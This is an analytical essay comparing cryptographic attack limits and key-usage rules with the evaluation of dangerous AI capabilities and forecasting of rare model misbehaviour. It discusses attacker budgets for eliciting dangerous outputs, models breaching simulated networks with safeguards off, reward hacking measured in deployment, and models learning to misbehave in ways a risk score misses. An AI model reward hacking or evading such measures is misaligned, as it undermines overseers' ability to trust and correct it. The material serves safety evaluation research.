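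The two cybersecurity benchmarks, which matter most for misuse, had no runs without feedback, so it is unknown how much feedback contributed. It probably contributed little, because a model that has retrieved a secret string or got into a database can usually see that it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback realistic where an outside check exists, such as running code. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that gains from extra computation are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method of searching for or verifying answers. When only a laboratory experiment could show whether an answer is right, the curve without feedback is the fairer guide to what an attacker could get.

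### No natural place to stop

A harder problem for this view is that the evaluator can't tell from a rising curve when to stop. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time at 50 million tokens and gains five points with each doubling. It would need 800 million tokens to reach 50%, and about 205 billion to reach 90%. At a dollar per million tokens, a single run that long would cost about $205,000. The evaluator has to stop somewhere, so the evaluation still has a fixed budget.

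In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) explains why this problem has become more serious. Some models improve with extra computation only up to the largest amount they used on any one task during training, so an evaluator who knew that amount could reasonably stop there. Other models keep improving far beyond it. Tillman regards this as a more recent development that makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate.

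AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This would work for HealthBench, at least for single long runs. It would not yet give a budget for the capture-the-flag tasks, because the latest models were still improving on them above 100 million tokens. AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets.

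Another solution is to choose the budget based on the threat model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) calls a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and suggests that developers ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. This again requires evaluators to choose a realistic attacker, but the choice matters less if they publish a curve of performance against budget. If one evaluator thinks a criminal group could afford 10 million tokens per attempt and another thinks 100 million, both can read their answer from the same curve. Bernstein's tables for ciphers similarly list how much work the best attack takes, mostly without giving a verdict. A company still has to pick a point on the curve to decide whether to add safeguards, but outsiders can see what it would have found at another point.

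A low fixed budget is still reasonable for comparing models with one another, as long as nobody treats the score as the most a model can do. AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking time horizons, because without it the latest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. It admits that the cap understates what the models can do.

Readers often can't tell which point on the curve a published score represents. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including research papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found that 69% did not report a token limit and 46% did not report how many answers the model could submit.

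### Rules that apply only to the model

If capability depends on the budget, rules based only on the model will miss part of it. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that the EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1 used about a third of that amount but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, partly by reasoning at length before it answered. This shows that training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. It is weaker evidence that a larger budget can make up for less training, because DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to reason at length.

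Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, extend the argument to anything that makes a model more capable after its main training. They divide the sources of these gains into inference (more computation while the model works), systems (tools, scaffolds and specialised fine-tuning) and assets that the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and Goemans and colleagues say it was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.

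Outsiders can keep making such gains after release, and a good scaffold costs far less than training a model, which weakens rules based on testing before release. More computation can also bring a small model up to the level of a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it combine and refine many of its own attempts. If the small model's weights are public, an attacker can use it without getting past a company's safeguards.

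Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For a model that runs on the company's own computers, this would set a stopping point for testing, which a rising curve does not provide. But the limit would apply to each call to the model, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in a single task. The limit also can't bind people who run a public model on their own machines.

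Goemans and colleagues propose that developers reassess their models after release as new techniques appear, and that other companies take on some duties. A firm whose product makes a model much more capable could run its own tests on that product. Cloud providers could look for unusual computation, although they concede that privacy law, cost and technical limits may make this impractical.

Critics can reply that the model still limits what repeated attempts can achieve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a recent example. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

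Goemans and colleagues accept that the underlying model matters and want to keep testing it. But they argue that even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models, gains from outside the model let more people reach dangerous capabilities. The argument is most persuasive for inference, because anyone with money can buy more tokens, and least persuasive for assets such as classified data, which few attackers can get.

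## Who controls the data, and what a success is worth

An attacker can usually buy more attempts at a model, but a passive attacker on a cipher only listens, and so can collect only what honest users encrypt. Many distinguishers, including the one based on repeated blocks in counter mode, can only combine data encrypted under the same key, so the attacker has to start again when users change the key.

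Replacing keys does not help against a bias like RC4's, which recurs under every key. But when an attack needs data encrypted under a single key, users can limit how far it gets by replacing that key, and modern standards specify when to do so.

### From a distinguishing bound to a usage limit

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects most web traffic. Programs that use its current version, TLS 1.3, normally have to support AES-GCM. This is an authenticated encryption scheme, which combines AES in counter mode with a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering.

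Luykx and Paterson work out how much data AES-GCM can safely protect in *Limits on Authenticated Encryption Use in TLS*. They assume that AES itself has no weakness and consider an attacker trying to tell which of two equally long messages a user encrypted. After q messages containing σ blocks in total, the attacker's advantage is at most

(σ + q + 1)² / 2^129.

TLS splits data into records of up to 2^14 bytes, or 2^10 AES blocks. If every record is full, σ is 2^10 × q, and the advantage stays below ε for up to about 2^54.5 × √ε records. The table gives this limit for several values of ε.

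| Attacker's advantage, at most | Full-size records | Data under one key (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-60 | 2^24.5 | 0.39 |
| 2^-50 | 2^29.5 | 12.4 |
| 2^-40 | 2^34.5 | 398 |
| 2^-30 | 2^39.5 | 12,738 |
| 2^-20 | 2^44.5 | 407,619 |
| 2^-10 | 2^49.5 | 13 million |

The TLS standard uses the first row. In 2018, its section on *Limits on Key Usage* advised programs to change the key before reaching 2^24.5 full-size records, about 24 million. It gave the overall safety margin as roughly 2^-57, which also covers the chance that an attacker forges a record. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) replaced that text in July 2026 and now requires programs to change the key or close the connection.

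The TLS limit has a better foundation than most of those in the eSTREAM disputes, because it follows from a proof, and it also leaves a large margin for error. The limit is about 0.39 terabytes. A distinguisher for AES in counter mode becomes likely to succeed only at around 2^68 bytes, some 760 million times as much. By contrast, the attack on WG v2 that Bernstein discussed needed only 15% more data than the cipher's limit allowed. If a program ignored the TLS limit and encrypted a petabyte under one key, the attacker's advantage would still be only about 2^-37, or one in 137 billion.

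*Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026), a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, extends this method to other algorithms and protocols. An application's designers choose the largest attacker advantage they will accept and derive its usage limits from that. In one example, with a maximum advantage of 2^-50 and messages of about 1,500 bytes, an application can encrypt about six billion messages under one AES-GCM key. The bound sets no such limit for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an alternative whose keystream blocks can repeat as random blocks do.

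Changing the key does not reset the total risk to zero, because an attacker who doesn't care whose messages to read can attack every key at once. For AES-GCM as TLS 1.3 uses it, Günther and colleagues bound the advantage against all keys together by

q × L × B / 2^127,

where q is the number of messages under all keys, L is the length of the longest message in blocks, and B is the most blocks that any one key encrypts. For a given amount of traffic, halving B halves the bound. In the example above, changing keys after about a million messages lets the application send 4.4 trillion messages in total, about 700 times as many as under a single key, at the same risk.

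Usage limits don't restrict the computation attackers do on their own machines. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2^80 AES operations could have cost less than $1 million in 2025. An attacker who used them to guess a 128-bit key would have a 2^-48 chance of finding it, or about one in 280 trillion, however little the victim encrypts. The defence against such guessing is a longer key.

In forgery, by contrast, the attacker supplies the attempts. Each forged message has a small chance of passing the receiver's check, so the standards limit how many failures a receiver may tolerate. TLS closes the connection after the first failure, while DTLS, its variant for less reliable networks, tolerates many. Günther and colleagues calculate that, with one algorithm that uses short tags, a receiver has to stop after about 8,000 failures to keep the attacker's chance of a successful forgery below 2^-50.

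### Sweet32

A usage limit protects people only if their software enforces it. In 2016 many programs still supported Triple-DES and Blowfish, two older ciphers with 64-bit blocks, whose birthday bound is only about 34 gigabytes. Triple-DES encrypted 1–2% of secure web connections, and Blowfish was the default in OpenVPN, a popular program for private network connections.

Cryptographers had long known that such ciphers need frequent key changes. *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) reports that the standard for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, recommended a new key after every gigabyte, but many popular SSH programs never implemented this. TLS software left key changes to the applications that used it, and OpenVPN had a mode that kept the same key indefinitely. An international standard even described these ciphers as safe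 up to the birthday bound, where the chance of a repeat is already 39%.

Bhargavan and Leurent estimated that an attacker who captured about 785 gigabytes of traffic encrypted under one key could recover a 16-byte secret, such as the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website. In laboratory tests reported on their website, *Sweet32*, they recovered the secret from 705 gigabytes of OpenVPN traffic in 18.6 hours and from 610 gigabytes of secure web traffic in 30.5 hours. They estimated that about 0.6% of secure connections to popular websites were vulnerable.

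In these tests, the attacker used a malicious web page to make the victim's browser produce the traffic, so an attacker can sometimes get a victim to encrypt more data. A usage limit would still have worked, because the program that holds the key can count the data regardless of what caused it to be sent.

The limit on data encrypted under one key has to be well below the birthday bound. In one of Bhargavan and Leurent's examples, an attacker needs 256 gigabytes of data if the key never changes and 4 terabytes, only 16 times as much, if it changes just before the bound. If the key changes after every megabyte, users can exchange about a petabyte before attacks become a serious concern.

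The affected organisations responded mainly by adding data limits or dropping the ciphers. OpenVPN planned a default limit of 64 megabytes per key, and Mozilla added data limits to Firefox. NIST planned to restrict Triple-DES to 2^20 blocks per key, or 8 megabytes, and to disallow it in TLS. These limits are much stricter than the one for AES-GCM because the ciphers' blocks are half the size.

Enforcement is still uneven. In a post to the TLS working group's mailing list, Preuß Mattsson points out that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, leaves each application to follow the TLS 1.3 limit. He calls this "poor security design" and wants TLS software to change keys automatically. A lapse matters little with AES because the margin is so large, but the same arrangement left Triple-DES exposed.

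### Who supplies the attempts on a model

For an AI model, the answer depends on how the developer makes it available.

If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company sees every query and can limit how many it answers. Attacking such a model is more like forgery than eavesdropping, because the defender decides how many attempts the attacker can make.

A cap on queries is a weaker defence than a limit on data under one key. A distinguisher's advantage against AES-GCM grows with the square of the data under one key, so dividing the same traffic evenly among k keys divides the total advantage by k. Dividing attempts at a model among accounts brings no such reduction, because the chance of at least one success depends only on the total number of attempts. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts from each of ten accounts is as likely to succeed as one who makes 30,000 from a single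 account. To enforce a cap, a company therefore has to recognise that the ten accounts belong together, while a TLS program only has to count its own records.

A cap on attempts also burdens honest customers more than changing an encryption key, which most users never notice. If a model succeeds at something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, a company would have to allow only about 100 attempts to hold an attacker's chance of success to 1%. A business that uses AI agents might run more tasks than that in a morning.

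The company can instead count only suspicious attempts, as a TLS receiver counts only failed forgeries. But the receiver always knows when a tag is wrong, while a company watching an agent probe a network may not know whether the customer is an attacker or the network's owner testing its defences. If the company bans an account after an average of 1,000 dangerous attempts, an attacker who needs 30,000 would use up about 30 accounts. Getting that many accounts is inconvenient and increases the risk of being caught, but a determined group could manage it.

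Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can count an attacker's attempts. The attacker runs the model on their own or rented machines, limited only by money, time and skill. In cryptography the nearest equivalent is guessing the key offline, which no usage limit can prevent. Cipher designers can defend against this by lengthening the key, since each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. Model developers have no comparable defence. They can try to make the dangerous behaviour rarer before release, but an attacker can then fine-tune the model to make it more common again.

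In mass deployment, a model may cause harm without any attacker. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10 billion queries. Nobody would search for that at $10 an attempt, because a 95% chance of finding it would cost about $300 billion. But a service that answers a billion ordinary queries a day would produce it about once every ten days. Forecasting such events from a small test is a separate problem.

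How much this matters depends on the behaviour. If the model gives dangerous instructions to a random user, that user probably didn't want them and may not recognise them. But an agent that deletes a company's records or attacks another computer does harm whether or not anyone wanted it to. Mass deployment therefore makes rare misbehaviour by the model much more serious, but adds less to the danger from rare answers that only an expert criminal could use.

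Günther and colleagues count messages under all keys together for a similar reason. But in their case somebody still has to collect the traffic and look for the one key that fails, whereas an agent's mistake takes effect without anyone looking for it.

### What one bit is worth

The two fields also differ in what the attacker gains. A distinguisher has two possible outputs, so a run yields at most one bit of information. That bit is usually uncertain, and its value depends entirely on the message. It was valuable to the observer of Bernstein's stockbroker, for example.

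Suppose a user encrypts one of two equally likely messages, and an attacker who guesses correctly gains a billion dollars. A random guess has a 50% chance of being right. An attacker with an advantage of 2^-60, the bound at the TLS limit, is right with probability at most 1/2 + 2^-61. The distinguisher therefore adds less than a billionth of a dollar to the attacker's expected gain.

A working result from a model is worth much more than a successful distinguisher. If an attempt has one chance in 10,000 of opening a network from which the attacker could steal $10 million, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average and might cost $10. Even a prize that large would not justify an attempt with an advantage of 2^-60.

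Rose and Hawkes would say that this is why distinguishers shouldn't count. But a distinguisher is sometimes a step towards something more valuable, and it matters how much more work that takes. In the *Sweet32* tests, the researchers expected the first repeated block after about 40 gigabytes. A repeat reveals only how two blocks of the message differ. To recover the whole secret, they expected to need 785 gigabytes, about 20 times as much. In the OpenVPN test, the first repeat came after 30 minutes and the secret after 18.6 hours.

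The distance between a distinguisher and message recovery also varies between modes of encryption. The tests attacked a mode called CBC, in which each repeated block immediately reveals something about the message. Counter mode becomes distinguishable after the same amount of data, but Bhargavan and Leurent note that an attacker needs much more work to recover any of the message. Two systems whose distinguishers need the same amount of data can therefore offer quite different protection.

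Paul and Ray (2015) conclude in *On Data Complexity of Distinguishing Attacks vs. Message Recovery Attacks* that recovering a message from a stream cipher takes significantly more data than the distinguisher it relies on. They find that the gap depends on how many samples the distinguisher uses as well as on the acceptable error rates, so a constant based on error rates alone can't convert one figure to the other. In a case study of RC4, they found that earlier estimates of the data needed for message recovery were too low.

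The reason is that a distinguisher chooses between two explanations, while message recovery has to pick the right value from many candidates. In the journal version, *On data complexity of distinguishing attacks versus message recovery attacks* (Paul and Ray, 2018), each candidate gets a score, and the attacker chooses the highest. Let δᵣ be the average lead of the correct value over candidate r in one sample, measured in standard deviations. After n samples, candidate r still beats the correct value with probability

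Φ(−√n × δᵣ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The attacker's chance of picking a wrong value is at least the largest of these probabilities and at most their sum. A byte has 255 wrong values, and each one gets its own chance to come out ahead by luck.

RC4's second byte illustrates the gap between detecting a bias and recovering plaintext. By a rough calculation, telling RC4 from random output with 95% reliability takes about 4,000 streams. Identifying the second byte of a message that a sender encrypts under many keys takes between 8,000 and 10,000 with the same reliability. The difference is only about a factor of two because this bias is unusually large and simple. The bias also reveals only one byte, and recovering the rest of the message requires biases at other positions, most of which are far weaker.

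So a distinguisher's data complexity is a lower bound on the effort an attacker would need, and often a poor estimate of it. People deciding what to do about a cipher want both figures, but cryptanalysts often publish only the data complexity.

Success in an AI hacking exercise is worth more than learning one bit of information about a ciphertext, but less than completing a real crime. A model finishes the exercise when it retrieves a secret string, but a criminal would still have to find a real target, avoid its security staff and sell what they stole.

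### Cost per success

The security company Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, this comes to c/p on average.

AISI found that cost per success on difficult security challenges first falls and then rises as evaluators allow longer runs. The invented figures below show why. They assume that a million tokens cost one dollar and that every run uses its full budget.

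| Budget per run (tokens) | Share of runs that succeed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 5 million | 5% | $100 |
| 10 million | 15% | $67 |
| 20 million | 25% | $80 |
| 50 million | 30% | $167 |

Going from 5 million to 10 million adds $5 to each run and ten percentage points to the success rate, so the extra successes cost $50 each. That is less than the previous average of $100 per success, so the average falls to $67. Going from 10 million to 20 million adds $10 to each run and another ten points. These extra successes cost $100 each, so the average rises.

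AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point on this curve, so that they neither miss successes nor pay for tokens that achieve nothing. That point is a good guide to what a patient attacker would spend, since they would abandon a run that is going badly and start another. It is less reliable as a measure of what the model can do, because the budget at that point in the table produces half as many successes per run as the largest one. An attacker who gets only one try, because the target will notice a failure, would choose the largest budget.

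Averaging over tasks can also mislead. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At a dollar per million tokens, a success costs $40 with the small budget and $167 with the large one. Twenty-five short runs use as many tokens as one long run. If each had a 5% chance on any task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, and there would be no reason to use long runs. But the 5% may come from a few easy tasks that the model solves every time. Short runs would then never solve the harder ones, however many the attacker paid for. Cost per success is useful to an attacker, or to anyone trying to predict what an attacker will do, only when it is calculated for a particular task.

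The measure is also an average, so an attacker who spends exactly the average cost of a success still has about a 37% chance of getting nothing. It is undefined when there are no successes, which is the usual result for the most dangerous tasks. If 300 runs at $10 each all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate p is below about 1%, and therefore that a success costs more than about $1,000, which is too low a bound to be very reassuring.

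The figure also usually leaves out the expert who sets up the attack, the time it takes and the risk of arrest. It therefore understates what an attack requires.

An attacker can reuse a software flaw, however. If a model finds one in a popular program, the attacker can use it against thousands of victims until someone repairs it, and can also sell it. The first success may cost $100,000 and the next thousand almost nothing. An attack that uses a distinguisher needs the same amount of data for every new key, so someone who captures 785 gigabytes to steal one login cookie has to capture as much again for the next victim.

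### $300,000 and 2^95 words

Comparing two weaknesses that both look unlikely to be exploited shows most clearly why it matters who controls the data and what a success is worth. In the first, a model completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt costs $10, about the average for AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. The second is SNOW's bias, which takes 2^95 words of keystream to detect.

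For the model, the 3/p estimate gives about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $10 each, these cost about $300,000, which is a lot for one person, but many companies, criminal groups and governments could easily afford it. A 50% chance requires about 6,900 attempts, or $69,000. If each attempt takes ten hours and the attacker can run 1,000 at a time, all 30,000 take less than two weeks.

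The SNOW distinguisher needs 2^95 words, or 2^97 bytes. Bhargavan and Leurent cite a forecast that global internet traffic would reach about 2^70 bytes in 2016. At that rate, the internet would take 2^27 (about 134 million) years to carry enough data, and one user would have to encrypt all of it under one key.

The main obstacle is getting the keystream, which only someone with the key can produce. Someone with the key doesn't need a distinguisher, and an attacker without it can't buy the keystream at any price, because the only people who could supply it are the ones under attack. Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. If producing a word of SNOW keystream takes no more work than an AES operation, then at the price Günther and colleagues give, 2^95 words would cost at most about $33 billion, and a large state could raise that much.

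The figure of $300,000 assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model succeeds once in 5,000 attempts on average, and a 50% chance that it can't do the task at all. The average is still one in 10,000, but 30,000 attempts now give only about a 50% chance of success, and spending more barely improves it. An attacker in this position may spend $300,000 without learning whether to continue. Real attackers rarely know the chance of success in advance, which probably discourages some of them.

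The other assumption is that the attacker can recognise a success. If each answer needs a laboratory check that costs $100, the 30,000 attempts cost $3.3 million instead of $300,000. A cheap preliminary test helps, but if it wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, the attacker is left with about 300 false leads and an average of three real successes. If checking each of these costs $1,000, checking them all would double the original $300,000 bill.

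## How well a small test predicts a larger one

Cryptanalysts calculated from SNOW's design that the distinguisher needs about 2^95 words of keystream, although nobody has ever run it against the cipher. The model's success rate of one in 10,000, by contrast, was only an assumption. Evaluators can't derive such a rate from a model's design, so they have to measure it with tens of thousands of attempts or estimate it from a smaller test. Both methods can be wrong by large factors.

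### Deriving a bias from a design

A cipher consists of simple operations that anyone can read in its specification. To derive a bias, a cryptanalyst replaces a hard-to-follow operation with a simpler one that gives the same result slightly more than half the time. If the replacement is right with probability ½(1 + ε), its bias is ε.

An attack usually needs many such steps, and if they are independent, their biases multiply. A step that is right 75% of the time has a bias of ½. Two of them combined are right when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, a bias of ¼. Detecting a bias of ε takes about 1/ε² samples.

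Cho and Pieprzyk (2007), in *Multiple Modular Additions and Crossword Puzzle Attack on NLSv2*, derived a bias of about 2^-37 for NLS v2 in this way, and from it calculated that the attack needs 2^74 words of keystream. They could not check the figure by running the attack, because generating that much keystream would have taken about 12 million years even on a quad-core computer from 2012.

### The scaled-down NLS v2

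In *On Distinguishing Attack Against the Reduced Version of the Cipher NLSv2*, Braško and Boor (2012) tested the method on a smaller cipher instead. They cut the internal register from 17 words to 11 and simplified the output function, but kept the component that causes most of the bias. The same kind of derivation gave a bias of 2^-22.16 for the small cipher, so an attack should need about 2^44 words of keystream. They ran the attack 20 times on that much keystream, and each run took almost six days.

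The distinguisher computes one bit for each word of keystream, and the derivation predicts slightly more zeros than ones. On average, 50.0473% of the bits were zeros. Braško and Boor conclude that the attack works and that the tests confirmed their assumptions.

The tests confirmed the direction of the bias but not its size. A share of 50.0473% means a bias of about 2^-10, roughly 4,400 times what the derivation gave. The derivation predicts about 1.9 million more zeros per run than an even split, slightly less than the ordinary chance variation of 2.1 million. The actual excess was 8.3 billion. With a bias that large, about a million words would have been enough to detect it, which the computer could generate in a fraction of a second.

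Braško and Boor do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the steps are not independent, so multiplying their biases gives the wrong answer. Another is that the derivation follows only one chain of approximations, while other chains may lead to the same output bits and add to the effect. A mistake in the reduced cipher or the test program could also have caused the gap.

The experiment can't show whether the full cipher has a similar gap. If it did, the attack would need about 2^50 words, or 4.5 petabytes, instead of 2^74. That would bring it within the limit of 2^64 bits per key that Bernstein used when he listed NLS v2 as unbroken. (Braško and Boor give the designers' limit as 2^80 words per key, which would allow even the original attack.)

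A derived data requirement can also be wrong because the bias may depend on the key. Cho and Pieprzyk's earlier *Crossword Puzzle Attack on NLS* describes an attack on the cipher's first version that worked for 90.3% of the possible values of one key-dependent word, so some keys were safer than the headline figure suggests. The derivation also covers only the best approximation found so far. The same paper found a bias of 2^-48 in NLS v2, which implies 2^96 words, but the attack that followed needed about four million times less data. Even if the derivation is right, it therefore shows only how much data is enough for a known attack, and smaller amounts may not be safe.

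### Extrapolating from the highest scores

AI evaluators have no comparable derivation. A developer can read every number in a model but can't calculate from them how often the model will do something dangerous. Jones and colleagues instead try to predict the result of a large test from a small one.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on an evaluator being able to learn something from a query even if it never produces the behaviour during testing. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour, and this is higher for some queries than for others. In most of their misuse experiments, they used the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. They calculated this from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, so they could measure even extremely small values without waiting for the answer to appear.

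They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the small test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed. This is their forecast for the worst of n queries.

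Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the answer about once in 2,400 attempts, while the worst query in a test of 1,000 would probably produce it only about once in a million.

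### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two Claude models and the base models they came from. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

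The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the simpler method. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer relying on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of these.

The method did better at forecasting how often a query would pass a given level of risk. Its average error was 0.76 to 0.84 powers of ten, compared with 3.31 to 4.04 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful content, which is closer to what an attacker wants. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

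Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores are few, so the line depends on which queries happen to be in the test, and that a small test may miss the extreme part of the distribution entirely. They also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, but real attackers change their queries in response to the model's responses. Their larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the line that far, although they suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation.

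### When the line is wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on eleven models, using 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Each forecast used only 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

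This was a harsh test, because 44 prompts is less than half the smallest set Jones and colleagues used, and the factors come from the size at which each model did worst. But larger tests did not always remove the error. In another experiment with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum made the deployment ten times the size of the test. The forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

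They trace these errors to the assumptions that the highest scores continue along a straight line and that the small test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. The second assumption is harder to check. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, and a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If those prompts have nothing in common with the rest, no line fitted to the other scores will predict them.

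Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecasts become accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecasts' squared error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. But training a model on a risk score can make the score less informative, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the score misses. So they recommend checking the trained model with measures not used in training.

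### Measuring rare behaviour with fewer samples

An evaluator can also measure a small probability with fewer samples instead of extrapolating to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this with importance sampling. The method samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely therefore gets a weight of one-thousandth. The weighted average estimates how often the original model misbehaves, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while direct sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

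Their results show that testing a single answer per query can be misleading. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 queries. After 10,000 samples per query, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

However, a precise figure for one query may not apply to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the queries without trying to make them more effective, and this often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. They could still predict the worst result among unseen queries from a sample of the others. But they divided the reworded queries at random, so most of the unseen ones were new wordings of queries already in the sample, which makes the result less impressive.

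In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate a small probability by multiplying larger ones. To find how often a model gives an extremely long answer, they find the length that one answer in ten exceeds, generate more prompts whose answers exceed it, find the length that one in ten of those answers exceeds, and so on. Six steps reach a length that one answer in a million exceeds. The derivation for NLS v2 also relies on multiplication, but here the evaluator measures each number on the model itself.

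The method sometimes needed as few as 200 evaluations, and it works on models that outsiders can only query. But the probabilities apply to prompts that a mathematical procedure assembled from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the new model's release, in its real conversations.

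The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. More samples would not have corrected these errors.

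Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. When a rate changed by at least half, they were more useful and predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The method also can't detect very rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues put the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one conversation in 33,000.

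### What a null result shows

When a test produces no failures, an evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained how to do this for medical trials in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If n patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This is the 3/p rule for repeated attempts, solved for the failure rate instead of the number of attempts. After 520 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

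Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails either once in 1,000 trials or, if a safety improvement has worked, once in 2,000. The likelihood ratio compares how probable 520 clean trials are in the two cases:

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by this number, so someone who started at 50% should end at about 44%. The test barely changes their belief because a clean result was likely at either rate (59% at the higher, 77% at the lower).

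If the rates are ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. A test can therefore give strong evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones. The table shows how many clean trials are needed to reduce the odds of a given failure rate relative to half that rate.

| Reduction in the odds | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
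|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The reduction someone should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require the hundredfold reduction.

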